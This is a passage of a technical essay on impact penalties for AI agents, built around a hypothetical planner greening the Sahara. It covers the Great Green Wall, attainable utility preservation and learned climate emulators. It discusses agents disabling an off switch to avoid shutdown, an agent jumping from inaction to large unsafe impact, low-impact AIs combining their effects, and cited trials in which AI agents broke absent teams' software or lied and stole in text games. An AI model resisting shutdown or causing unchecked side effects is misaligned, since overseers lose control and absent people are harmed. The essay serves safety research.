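Suppose the planner's forecasts are correct and it uses a stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts. For the planting that crosses the threshold, the simulated future with the planting is green and the one without it is desert, so the penalty is large. For every later planting, both futures are green because the baseline already includes the new state, so the planner can finish the programme almost without penalty.

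Reversing the shift to green would be much harder than causing it. Once the region is fully green, the planner would have to clear more than 60% of it before the desert could return by itself. As with thinning shrubs to cool the Arctic, a stepwise measure that penalises every change would discourage this repair, while one that uses inaction from the start as its baseline would encourage it.

The threshold can also move. Suppose the planner stops planting at 30% cover, below a threshold of 40%, and keeps watering. If global warming then raises P₀ from 110 to 125 millimetres, the threshold falls to 25%, and the existing plants can spread on their own. No new planting caused the crossing, so a stepwise penalty has no action to penalize. The effect still counts under an inaction baseline, because an unplanted Sahara would have stayed a desert at 125 millimetres.

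### Lowering the penalty weight

Starting with a very high β and lowering it slowly may not avoid these problems, because a single reduction can take an agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that this could happen even after a million small reductions that had no effect.

The planting example shows how such a jump can arise. Suppose the threshold is known to be 40%, the deviation equals the share of the desert that ends up green, and the governments use one of two reward schemes. The first rewards any extra rain, even if it depends on constant watering, but each further increase earns less. A green share g earns 20g − 10g² points, or 10 for the whole desert. The second awards 10 points only if the rain will last without watering.

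| Toy numbers | Green share if any rain earns reward | Green share if only lasting rain does |
|---|---|---|
| β = 25 | 0% | 0% |
| β = 16 | 20% | 0% |
| β = 11 | 40% | 0% |
| β = 9 | 40% | 100% |
| β = 5 | 100% | 100% |

With the first reward, the designer sees the planner do more as β falls and can stop at a modest programme, although the planner still jumps from 40% to 100% at a β of 6. With the second, the planner goes directly from doing nothing to greening the whole desert when β drops below 10. Lowering β in smaller steps wouldn't help, because the only lasting states are desert and full cover.

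Armstrong and Levinstein also propose limiting the task reward, so that an enormous gain can't outweigh the penalty for an enormous impact. That is good protection against a planner rewarded for ever more rain, but the second reward is already limited to 10 points and the jump still occurs. Their more basic worry is that a safe value may not exist. People would report and discuss the mere fact that an AI had done something, which could affect economic policy and the development of AI. If the AI could predict those effects, any visible action might count as a large impact.

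### Caps and trials

A cap limits the deviation directly, so there is no penalty weight to adjust. Lindner and colleagues note that a penalty weight can be understood as the setting that leads an agent to the same plan as a hard limit would. In the first version above, a β of 14 and a cap of 30% both lead to 30% cover. But the two methods can lead to different plans when the outcome can jump. In the second version, the designer could gradually relax a cap from 0% to 99% and the planner would still do nothing, but with a β slightly below 10, it would turn the whole desert green.

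The cap has to apply to the running total since the project began, because a cap on each planting would allow all 100. It could limit the chance that the whole programme crosses the threshold. If the threshold could be anywhere between 20% and 60% of the area planted, a 10% limit on that chance would stop the planner after 24 plantings. A simpler rule would limit the planted area to 20%, the lowest threshold considered possible. The planner wouldn't need a good climate forecast to follow this rule, but people would have to revise the limit if the background rainfall changed.

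Staged trials could help locate the threshold, but they would take a very long time. As a toy calculation, suppose the planner plants 10% of the desert, which adds 25 millimetres of rain, and annual rainfall has a standard deviation of 40 millimetres. If it compares equal periods before and after planting, each period must last about 20 years for the increase to equal two standard errors. That would show that a feedback exists, but the threshold depends on the feedback's strength. With P₀ at 110, the two published strengths, 276 and 217 millimetres, put the threshold at 32% and 60%. Measuring the strength with a standard error of 10% of its value would take about 500 years in each period.

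The planner could also look for warning signs, because a system close to a tipping point often varies more and recovers more slowly from disturbances. In the version of the model with a tipping point, vegetation varied more in the centuries before the collapse. *Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)* (2024) reports flickering in sediments from southern Ethiopia, which ENN's *It Flickers, Then It Tips* explains as the climate alternating between two stable states before the final change. Rural 21's *Understanding the Green Sahara's collapse* describes a new statistical method that accounts for day-to-day persistence in the weather. The method also found a clear warning before the western Sahara lost its plants, but this test used simulated vegetation and rainfall. It therefore shows that the method works on a model's collapse, while the debate about the real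 collapse continues.

All these signals come from a green region that dried out over centuries, whereas the planner would approach the shift from the desert side within decades. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* warns that the usual indicators become harder to interpret when rainfall patterns are changing, and every planting would change them.

Trials still have one advantage. The plants spread slowly just after the crossing, so if the planner pauses and notices in time, it can go back by clearing plants from a few per cent of the desert. It needs advance permission to do that, and a baseline that doesn't penalise the clearing.

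A cap on one planner's total also fails if there are several planners. Suppose two countries each use a planner that may plant up to 24% of the desert, and each planner calculates its risk without counting the other's planting. Each would accept a 10% chance of crossing the threshold, but together they could plant 48% of the desert, which would raise the chance to 70%.

Armstrong and Levinstein recognise that several low-impact AIs could have a large impact together. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, but they call this a patch for one problem and don't claim that it makes the approach safe. Here it would probably make things worse, because each planner would ignore the other's shrubs. They use the same effect deliberately in an example where two AIs help aim a laser to deflect an asteroid. One AI supplies the horizontal coordinate and the other supplies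 the vertical one. Each calculates its impact as if the other were switched off, in which case the laser would probably miss and its own answer would have little impact. With both coordinates, the laser hits the asteroid. To prevent two planners from greening the Sahara together, the governments would have to set one limit for the whole desert and count everyone's plantings towards it.

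## Africa's Great Green Wall: attainable utility preservation and harm to absent people

A single limit on planting would also have to apply to the Great Green Wall, which 11 African countries adopted in 2007. The original plan was a belt of trees about 7,000 kilometres long and 15 kilometres wide along the southern edge of the Sahara, from Senegal to Djibouti. The wall is the closest real counterpart to the planner's scheme, and climate scientists have simulated it under future greenhouse gas levels instead of Earth's orbit of 6,000 years ago.

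Most of the rain caused by the wall would fall on the countries that plant it, but people with no say in the project might also gain or lose from it. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the best-known alternative to relative reachability, penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. Whether this protects absent people depends on which goals the designer picks and whose abilities the penalty measures.

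### Slow progress on the ground

The wall's founders hoped to restore 100 million hectares of degraded land and create about 10 million jobs (Cruxên, 2026, *The Failures of the "Great Green Wall"*). Baker (2019) reported a cost of $8 billion. Governments have since replaced the continuous wall with a patchwork of projects that regrow vegetation, retain water and conserve existing plants in areas with 100 to 400 millimetres of rain a year.

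Progress on the Great Green Wall has been poor. Cruxên, introducing an essay by Valerio Bini and Alessio Iocchi, calls the project a "phantom mega-development project". The magazine Geographical describes one failed plot in Senegal of five barren hectares with three empty cement wells. Agbo (2024), in *The Great Green Wall*, blames environmental, cultural and political obstacles.

These failures matter to an impact measure because an inaction baseline has to include whatever the existing projects achieve, along with any natural greening.

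### Wetter summers and hotter springs

Ingrosso and Pausata (2024), in *Contrasting consequences of the Great Green Wall*, simulated four versions of the project with increasingly dense vegetation. They ran each version under a low and a high emissions pathway, using a regional climate model with grid boxes about 13 kilometres across, and compared each run with one that had the same emissions pathway but no wall.

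| Change due to the wall | Low density | Medium | High | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer rain | Not significant | More in the western Sahel | 100–200 mm more in the western Sahel | 100–200 mm more across the Sahel |
| Summer temperature | Not significant | Up to 1.5 °C cooler | 0.5–1 °C cooler over a wider area | About twice the cooling of the high version |
| Nights above 20 °C, per year | About 10 more | Over 25 more in places | Over 25 more in places | Over 25 more in places |
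| Days of high heat stress, per year, with high emissions | Up to 20 more | 20–40 more | 20–40 more | Over 50 more in places |

The heat-stress row shows how many more days have a heat index above levels that are already unusual today. The heat index combines temperature and humidity to estimate how hot the air feels.

In summer, the plants release water into the air, deeper storm clouds form, and the clouds and rain cool the ground. In the high and extreme versions of the wall, the longest dry spell of the year shortens by as much as 52 days in the central Sahel. But from March to May, the soil is too dry for the plants to release much water. Their dark leaves still absorb more sunlight than bare ground, and the extra humidity slows cooling at night. This is already the hottest time of year, and the wall makes it about 0.25 to 1 °C warmer in the planted area. Heat stress also rises well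 beyond that area because the humidity spreads.

The low-density version of the wall shortens dry spells by up to 40 days in places, but it does not significantly increase total summer rain, and it still adds hot nights and days of heat stress. An impact penalty that only led the planner to plant more thinly could therefore remove most of the extra rain and leave some of the extra heat.

### Farther from the wall

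With dense planting, rain also increases in southern Nigeria, Cameroon and the Central African Republic, including in places far from the planted area. Nigeria's capital, Abuja, moves from "moderately humid" to "humid" on the aridity index that Ingrosso and Pausata use, which is based on rain and temperature. Many farmers there might welcome the change, but nobody consulted them.

There is little evidence about effects beyond Africa. Ingrosso and Pausata's *On the climate impacts of four different Great Green Wall scenarios* (2024) reports no significant change in the number or strength of Atlantic tropical cyclones, even though the waves in the winds over Africa changed strongly. Dandoy and colleagues also found that storm numbers didn't consistently follow those waves. But Ingrosso and Pausata's regional model takes sea temperatures as inputs, so it can't show a change in El Niño, and it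 leaves out the warmer water to which Dandoy and colleagues attributed some of their extra storm activity.

Ingrosso and Pausata (2022) write in *On the potential impact of the Great Green Wall* that a stronger West African monsoon could affect the tropical Atlantic, the equatorial Pacific and the Arctic. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, says it could also affect the Indian monsoon. Pausata told The Weather Network, for *What is Africa's Great Green Wall*, that few studies have looked at such distant effects. A designer therefore has to choose an impact measure before anyone knows which distant people the wall might affect.

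### What the agent could still achieve

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced AUP with the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers made a mistake in the reward. They can correct the reward afterwards, but the equipment stays broken. The robot should therefore stay able to do the right task, even though it doesn't yet know what that task is.

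AUP approximates this with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which are other goals that the agent could have had. For each goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward for that goal that the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then devoted itself to goal i. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

and the agent's reward becomes

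r(s, a) − β · penalty(s, a) / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

The agent loses reward for actions that change how well it could pursue the auxiliary goals, but it doesn't pursue those goals. The division expresses the penalty as a fraction of the total auxiliary reward the agent could earn after doing nothing, so multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by a thousand doesn't change the penalty.

The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because penalizing only losses doesn't discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown, as the off-switch test of relative reachability showed.

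### Five small rooms

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid:

- pushing a crate into a corner for good;
- bumping into a person who paces back and forth;
- disabling an off switch;
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back;
- stopping a pallet on its way to someone.

They drew 30 auxiliary reward functions at random, so none of them described the side effect. They also tested versions of AUP with one feature changed.

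| Best outcome reached? | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP without rollouts | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP penalising only losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP with the inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP with the starting state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
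| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Relative reachability did worse than AUP here, but it penalised only losses and used the inaction baseline. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five tests if it used AUP's stepwise baseline and, like AUP, penalised gains as well as losses. The results are therefore better evidence for those two choices than for using auxiliary goals. AUP's practical advantage is that it doesn't have to compare every state with every other.

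The off switch shows why rollouts matter. An agent that does nothing for one step can still disable the switch at the next, so disabling it now seems to change little. With one auxiliary goal of staying switched on and a discount factor of 0.996, this comparison gives a penalty of 1 before scaling, while comparing with an actual shutdown gives 250. The full version of AUP simulates inaction up to the ninth time step before comparing the agent's prospects. The exact length of the rollout didn't affect the results as long as the relevant events fell within it.

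### SafeLife and the single random goal

SafeLife is a much larger test. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so small changes can spread chaotically. SafeLife's makers, Wainwright and Eckersley, wrote in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that AUP needed further research before anyone could use it in large, changing worlds. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then tested AUP in SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020).

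Their agent earned points for building grey patterns or removing red cells. Green patterns had no effect on its reward. To measure side effects, the experimenters compared the green cells at the end of each episode with where those cells would have been if the agent had done nothing, and they never showed the agent the resulting score.

Random goals of the earlier kind would have been too hard to learn in a world with billions of states. Instead, the agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each view of the surroundings into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this reward, and then trained on its real task with the penalty. The results below compare it with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

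| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Task reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The bottom row is the most relevant to climate because that world keeps changing by itself. A simpler penalty on any difference from the starting state did well on side effects in the three static worlds, but when new cells kept appearing, the agent usually wandered without earning any reward.

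A single auxiliary goal worked surprisingly well, but using four or eight didn't bring the improvement that Turner and colleagues expected from the gridworlds. Side effects tended to increase when the agent trained on more varied worlds, and the agent stopped moving entirely above a certain penalty weight.

### A rice harvest in India

To apply AUP to the wall, we could give the planner two auxiliary goals. The local goal is to keep the wells in a district of Senegal full, and the distant one is to produce a large rice harvest in India. Suppose that planting uses a little of the water in Senegal and changes the Indian monsoon, so that Indian farmers lose 40% of their harvest. This loss is invented, since nobody has shown that the wall would harm or help Indian farming.

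The planner could attain 10 on either goal after doing nothing. Planting lowers this to 9.5 for the local goal and earns a task reward of 10. Improving existing farms earns 6 and is assumed, for simplicity, to have no side effects.

| Toy numbers, with β = 20 | Distant goal after planting | Scaled penalty | Score for planting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local goal only | Not included | 0.05 | 9 | Plant |
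| Both goals, world model lacks the link to India | 10 | 0.025 | 9.5 | Plant |
| Both goals, link included, planner can't help the farmers | 6 | 0.225 | 5.5 | Improve farms |
| Both goals, link included, planner could replace most of the lost harvest | 9.5 | 0.05 | 9 | Plant |

The planner chooses the farms only if the designer has included the harvest, the world model connects the harvest to the planting, and the planner couldn't make up the loss. Including the harvest without that connection is worse than leaving it out, because the harvest then adds nothing to the change in attainable utility but doubles the total that this change is divided by, which halves the penalty.

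The last row shows the more basic problem. Q_i measures how much rice the planner could harvest if that were its only goal. A planner with enough money and pumps could irrigate the fields that the monsoon no longer waters, so its ability to produce rice hardly changes. The farmers still lose 40% of their crop, because the planner's task is to bring rain to North Africa and nothing rewards it for sending the pumps. A more capable planner would therefore receive a smaller penalty for the same harm.

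In that case AUP has still done what its designers intended. If the governments later told the planner to protect Indian rice, it could. But the farmers would have to persuade governments on another continent to give that order, and they wouldn't recover the crops they lost in the meantime.

One remedy is to measure the farmers' prospects instead of the planner's. The auxiliary value would be the best harvest the farmers could grow with their own means, which would fall from 10 to 6 no matter how many pumps the planner owned. To calculate this, the planner would need a model of what the farmers can do, including whether they could switch crops or dig wells. Turner and colleagues mention earlier work that preserves the value another agent can attain, but AUP itself neither assumes nor models other agents.

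Farmers in the Sahel need this protection too. If all the auxiliary goals concern rain and plant cover, none of them measures how many days a labourer can safely work outdoors in April, which the simulations suggest would fall. Local food production could be another auxiliary goal. Wang, Dallimer and Scott (2024) found in *Effects of land use change on ecosystem services* that carbon storage and water regulation tend to rise and fall together in the wall's area, but both involve trade-offs with food production.

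### Do random goals carry over?

A supporter of AUP could reply that the designer doesn't need to think of rice. As few as five random goals were enough in the gridworlds, although none described the side effect, and one was enough in SafeLife. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) hopes that an agent that stays able to pursue random goals will also stay able to pursue the correct one.

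Attainable utility preservation works if the same events help or hinder many goals. A broken machine affects every goal that requires it, and switching off the planner affects nearly all of its goals. But a failed rice harvest in India affects few of the goals that a planner in Africa might have.

A toy calculation shows how the signal weakens. Suppose, as in the gridworlds, that each random goal gives every complete outcome a random value between 0 and 1. A planner pursuing that goal would bring about the most valuable outcome it can reach, which is worth M/(M + 1) on average if it can reach M outcomes. Planting rules out the half of the outcomes in which the harvest is good.

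| Toy numbers: outcomes within reach before planting | Average fall in attainable value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.076 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 |

Losing half of the options makes a visible difference in a small room, but a planner that loses half of a million options can nearly always find another outcome that suits a random goal almost as well. Drawing more random goals makes the estimate of this average more precise but doesn't make the average larger.

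The designer could multiply β by a million, but that would also magnify the penalty for changes in the planner's own means. If spending part of its budget cut its options from a million to a thousand, its attainable value would fall by 0.001, a thousand times as much as when the harvest fails. AUP with random goals therefore penalizes changes in the planner's power much more than harm to people the planner doesn't depend on. That suits Turner's concern about agents that seek power, but gives the farmers little protection.

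Random goals may instead each depend on a single feature of the world. If the planner's description of the world had 1,000 features and the harvest were one of them, there would be about a 3% chance that at least one of 30 random goals depended on the harvest.

SafeLife avoids the worst of this because its auxiliary goal comes from compressing what the agent sees, so it responds to common patterns. But the agent sees only a square of 25 by 25 cells centred on itself and can disturb green patterns just by approaching them, so the damage tends to start within view. A planner that learned its goal in the same way from satellite images of the Sahel would get a goal about the Sahel. If it compressed images of the whole world into a single number, that number would probably reflect the seasons much more than the rice crop in one country.

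SafeLife shows that AUP can work in a large and chaotic world, but it doesn't test harm far outside the agent's view. To cover such harm, the designer would have to choose goals tied to particular people and places, which would bring back the long list that random goals were supposed to replace.

### The absent team

In the main trial of remedies in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, two agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna worked on shared code. One agent needed a change that the other could make, but the obvious way to make it would break an absent team's software. Each version of the trial had 200 such tasks.

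After each task, tests written for the absent teams checked whether their software still worked, and both agents lost 10 points for every failure. This penalty didn't depend on the agents' own abilities. Two other versions replaced the penalty with feedback before the next task. Raw feedback listed the failed tests and the changed files involved. Causal feedback also identified the exact change responsible, by restoring only that piece of code and checking whether the test then passed.

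| | Favours granted | Share of favours that did harm | Harmful favours | Harmless favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 155 | 43.9% | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty | 141 | 24.1% | 34 | 107 |
| Raw feedback | 165 | 25.5% | 42 | 123 |
| Causal feedback | 174 | 20.7% | 36 | 138 |

The counts are calculated from the published percentages. Causal feedback prevented about as much harm as the penalty, and agents given this feedback granted 31 more harmless favours. Penalised agents also received a running record of the points they had lost and why, so some of the penalty's benefit may have come from that information. When agents knew what they had broken, they often found a safer way to help, such as adding a new setting instead of changing the shared one.

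A climate planner would have three disadvantages by comparison. The researchers had checked that every task had a harmless solution, but there may be no way to strengthen the West African monsoon without distant effects. They also reset the code between tasks, so damage never accumulated. Finally, causal feedback requires undoing one change while keeping everything else the same. Scientists can do that in a climate model by removing the shrubs and running it again, but in the real world they can't restore last year's monsoon to see whether the harvest recovers.

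The experiment does support writing down what absent people need, because that is how its tests protected the absent teams. For the wall, people in India, Nigeria and elsewhere could list the conditions they need, and the planner could check its forecasts against that list before each planting.

### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) extends AUP in a way that makes it easier to include absent people. It replaces the agent's abilities with scores from any set of overseers, which could be people, simple rules or other AI models. The penalty for an action is the sum of the differences between each overseer's score for that action and its score for a safe default. A farmers' association in India could be an overseer, and its score wouldn't depend on how many pumps the planner owned.

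Their method also adjusts the penalty weight as it goes along. The designer chooses an acceptable average rate of harm, α. After each decision, the controller observes the harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, and updates the weight:

new β = β + η(harm − α)

The step size η sets how quickly the weight β changes. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.1, a fully harmful decision raises β by 0.095, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm eventually falls to α or below, whatever situations the agent meets. The proof assumes that the default is always harmless and that the agent always chooses the default when β is high enough.

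They tested the method in text adventure games in which the player can lie, steal or hurt people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked its options for problems such as dishonesty or unfairness. In one game, oversight with a target of 10% reduced the agent's rate of avoidable violations from 21.5% to 10.9% and its reward from 54 to 49. In another, the rate fell from 30% to 8.2%, but the reward also fell, from 435 to 332.

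One test compares the self-adjusting version of AUP with ordinary AUP, which uses a fixed weight. An agent crosses a grid that fills with animals in summer and empties in winter, and it does harm when it steps on a square with animals. When both methods did harm on about 22.5% of steps, the self-adjusting agent earned a reward of 70 and the fixed-weight agent earned 62. In a sample winter run, the fixed-weight agent waited in one place for up to 33 steps and visited 19 squares, while the self-adjusting agent visited 36.

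The adjustment can follow the seasons because the agent learns of the harm immediately. A year in this world lasts 50 steps, so if news of each harm arrived 25 steps late, the controller would raise the weight in winter because of animals the agent had stepped on in summer.

### Feedback after fifty years

Overman and Bayati also prove a limit for delayed feedback. If the controller learns about each harm at most D decisions later, the average harm over the first n decisions is at most

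α + (G/η + D + 1)/n

G is how far the initial β lies below a level that always leads to the safe default. The delay adds D/n, which is negligible for an agent that makes thousands of decisions with a delay of only a few, but not for a planner that makes one decision a year and waits 50 years for the results.

| Toy limits on average harm, with α = 0.05 and G/η = 10 | Immediate feedback | Feedback after 50 years |
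|---|---|---|
| After 50 years | 0.27 | No useful limit |
| After 100 years | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| After 1,000 years | 0.06 | 0.11 |

If feedback takes 50 years, the formula guarantees nothing for the first 50 years, because harm can't exceed 1 anyway. The planner could make 50 harmful decisions in a row before the controller first changed the weight. More frequent decisions wouldn't help much. With monthly decisions, D would be 600 instead of 50, and the delay would still add 50 years divided by the time elapsed.

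Starting with a high β is safer, but it postpones the problem. The planner would do nothing for 50 years, and then the controller would begin to lower β because the results were harmless. Once β fell too low, the planner could make harmful decisions for another 50 years before the first bad result arrived.

By then the safe default might no longer be safe. If earlier plantings had passed a threshold and started to spread on their own, doing nothing would still lead to harm, and the proof would no longer apply. Overman and Bayati also warn that their method suits long-run rates better than extremely rare catastrophes. A planner could keep its average rate of harmful decisions at 5% and still make one that changed the monsoon for centuries.

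The controller must also not count missing results as evidence of safety, so the delayed version updates the weight β only when a result arrives. If a designer instead counted every year without a complaint as harmless, β would fall by 0.005 a year with the values above, and would drop from a starting value of 0.5 to 0.25 before the first bad harvest. Farmers would then have to recognise that a planting project in Africa had caused their loss, and they might never be sure because harvests vary so much from year to year.

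A designer could avoid the wait by using a climate model to predict the harm and giving the controller that prediction straight away. Random errors would average out, but a consistent error wouldn't. If the model always underestimated the harm by 0.3, the controller's reported rate could be 5% while the real rate stayed at 35%.

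## Learned climate models as the planner's forecaster

To use predicted harm in place of feedback that arrives decades late, the planner needs a forecast for every plan it considers, but conventional climate models are slow. The conventional model CM4 simulates about 16 years a day on 6,399 processor cores, according to *SamudrACE* (Duncan, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Researchers are now building emulators, neural networks trained to imitate a climate model or the recorded weather. An emulator can simulate about 1,500 years a day on a single graphics processor.

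Using a learned climate model, or emulator, as the forecaster would make it practical for the planner to run thousands of long forecasts. But the forecasts might miss the effects of a green Sahara, because emulators leave out many of the parts of the climate that produce those effects.

### Three fast models

ACE2, from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next. *ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024) describes one version trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather based on observations, and another trained on output from a conventional model called SHiELD. The ERA5 version reproduced the way El Niño shifts tropical rain. It also formed tropical cyclones in about the right regions, though 28% more of them than the same detection method finds in ERA5.

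NeuralGCM, the hybrid model that Hakim and Agrawal used to alter hurricanes, calculates large-scale winds with conventional equations and smaller processes with a neural network. About a third of its early simulations broke down before reaching 30 years, but newer versions have completed runs of 46 years.

SamudrACE joins ACE2 to an ocean emulator called Samudra. Every five days the atmosphere passes heat, water and wind stress to the ocean, which returns sea temperatures and sea ice. In 200-year runs, SamudrACE produces El Niños about every three years, as CM4 does. Its La Niñas are too weak, reaching 1.6 °C below normal compared with 2.4 °C in CM4.

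| | ACE2 | NeuralGCM | SamudrACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | ERA5 or SHiELD | ERA5 | 155 years of CM4 under pre-industrial conditions |
| Sea temperatures | Supplied by the user | Supplied by the user | Calculated |
| Other changeable inputs | Sea ice, sunlight, carbon dioxide | Sea ice, sunlight | Sunlight |

None of these inputs describes plants, dust or the reflectivity of the ground. According to *GCMagicc v1* (2026), carbon dioxide is the only human influence on the climate that ACE2 takes as a separate input. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025) notes that NeuralGCM has no land component and no input for greenhouse gases or airborne particles.

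A planner that used ACE2 unmodified would therefore give it the same inputs with or without the planting. The two forecasts would be identical, so the penalty would be zero even for changes in rain over the Sahara itself.

Raising the emulator's land temperatures by hand at every step wouldn't reproduce a green Sahara, because in simulations a green Sahara has a cooler surface in summer.

### Today's climate and the response to a change

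An emulator can reproduce today's climate very well and still respond wrongly to a change, because the training data may not show what caused what. As a toy example, suppose that carbon dioxide and sea temperatures always rise together in the data, and the land warms by 1.5 °C for each degree of sea warming. An emulator could fit those data by predicting the land's warming from sea temperature, from carbon dioxide or from any mixture of the two. If a designer then warms the seas by 4 °C and leaves carbon dioxide alone, an emulator that uses only sea temperature predicts 6 °C of warming over land, and one that uses only carbon dioxide predicts none.

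Older versions of ACE2 had this problem and predicted that the land would cool when the seas were 4 °C warmer. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, fixed it with better training data. They ran SHiELD nine times for five years each, warming the seas by 1 °C a year and drawing a new carbon dioxide level at random every 30 days. A new emulator whose training data included most of those runs matched SHiELD's response to the 4 °C warming with a typical error of 0.22 °C. It needed fewer total years of training data than the older versions.

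*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight learned models trained only on ERA5. Most reproduced the recent climate more accurately than CM4's atmosphere model does. With seas 4 °C warmer, a version of NeuralGCM and DLESyM gave roughly the expected result, in which the land warms more than the sea. Three others, including a version of ACE2, predicted cooler land. A model's accuracy for the recent climate was therefore a poor guide to its response to a large change.

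No published test of these models seems to have changed the land cover anywhere. The Sahara is a desert throughout the ERA5 record, so an emulator trained on it has no example of the change the planner proposes.

Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, come closest, although their test changes the Earth's orbit and not the vegetation. They trained an ocean emulator on about 290 years of a conventional model's pre-industrial simulation, then gave it heat and winds from the same model's mid-Holocene run and compared the resulting ocean temperatures.

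In the tropical Pacific, the emulator's pattern of change had a correlation of 0.64 with the conventional model's and 73% of its strength. In the Indian Ocean, it had only 33% of the strength. Between 200 and 1,000 metres down, the two models' patterns had practically no correlation worldwide. Even the good results may overstate the emulator's skill as a forecaster, because the conventional model had already calculated the winds and heat.

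If an emulator understated every effect by the same fraction, a designer could compensate by raising β. But when an emulator understates changes in the Indian Ocean much more than changes in the Pacific, the penalty favours plans that cause damage in the Indian Ocean.

Subel and Zanna also found that further training could improve the emulator's fit to the pre-industrial climate without improving its response to the new one, so a designer can't choose the best forecaster by its training score. The emulator's total response was also close to the sum of its separate responses to wind and heat. That may be accurate for this orbital change, but an emulator that mostly adds up effects could miss a threshold that two plantings cross only together.

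### Missing soil water and inherited errors

Plants and rain reinforce each other in the Sahara partly through the soil, which stores water from one storm and releases it over the following weeks. Zhang (2026), in *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, tested whether emulators capture this delayed effect by correlating each day's evaporation with the rain two to four weeks earlier. From June to August, three versions of ACE2 reproduced only 17–23% of the correlation found in their training data, and NeuralGCM reproduced 19%. The ACE2 versions have no variable for soil moisture. In the training data, adjusting for soil moisture removed more than 90% of the correlation, so the missing variable probably explains most of the loss.

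Zhang separates the errors an emulator introduces from those already in the model or record it was trained on. SHiELD has 1.2 to 3.2 times as many hot days over land as ERA5, depending on the temperature threshold. The version of ACE2 trained on SHiELD reproduces this excess, while the version trained on ERA5 roughly matches the actual number.

An emulator trained on real weather avoids a parent model's errors, but its training data include no green Sahara. Simulations can include one, but conventional models tend to give it too little rain, and an emulator trained on them would probably copy that error. Testing the emulator on further simulations from its parent model wouldn't reveal the problem. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that such tests establish that an emulator matches its reference model, which may itself differ from the Earth.

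### Which effects each kind of model could show

Suppose designers do build an emulator that accepts shrubs as an input. Whether it can predict a weaker El Niño still depends on its ocean. In simplified form, the effect is a product of three links:

effect on El Niño = a × b × c

Here a is how much the shrubs change the winds over the Atlantic, b is how much a change in wind warms the water, and c is how much each degree of warming weakens El Niño. An atmosphere-only model uses the same sea temperatures with and without the shrubs, so b is zero and the whole effect is zero, however accurate a and c are.

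Running the model more times doesn't help, because every run gives exactly zero. A planner that asked people for help only when its forecasts disagreed would see perfect agreement and not ask. The designer could supply sea temperatures from a coupled simulation of the plan, but someone would have to run the slow coupled model first.

A slab ocean is a cheap compromise. It treats the upper sea as a layer of still water that obeys

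C · dT/dt = F + Q

T is the water's temperature, C is the heat needed to warm it by one degree, F is the heat it gains through the surface, and Q is the heat that currents bring. The modeller fixes Q in advance. If less dust lets more sunlight reach the Atlantic, F rises and the water warms. But upwelling of cold water is part of the fixed Q, so weaker trade winds can't reduce it. El Niño depends on changes in upwelling, so a slab ocean can't produce it.

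The next table assumes that each kind of model can accept shrubs as an input.

| Kind of model | Learned example | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere with fixed sea temperatures | ACE2, NeuralGCM | Saharan rain, shifts in high-altitude winds, the direct part of an Amazon drought | Every change in sea temperature, and whatever follows from it |
| Atmosphere with a slab ocean | ACE2-SOM | Also seas that warm under cleaner air | El Niño, ocean currents, loss of sea ice |
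| Atmosphere with a full ocean | SamudrACE, ACE2-NEMO | Also El Niño, Atlantic overturning, Arctic sea ice | Plants that spread or die back, and the dust that follows |
| Full ocean, living vegetation and dust | None of the models above | Also thresholds, and the desert's return when tending stops | Anything its equations get wrong |

*ACE2-SOM* (2024) acknowledges that its model lacks ocean circulation and changing sea ice. *ACE2-NEMO* (2026) couples ACE2 to a conventional ocean model, so only the atmosphere is learned. Vegetation emulators also exist, but nobody seems to have joined one to a learned atmosphere and ocean. These emulators would have similar difficulty with new conditions. *Tabular Foundation Models as Emulators for Forecasting Terrestrial Ecosystem Dynamics* (2026) notes that one trained on the present climate has to extrapolate when temperature and rainfall leave the range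 in its data.

Conventional models have gaps too, such as the missing dust in the solar-farm simulations by Lu and colleagues.

### Six million simulated years

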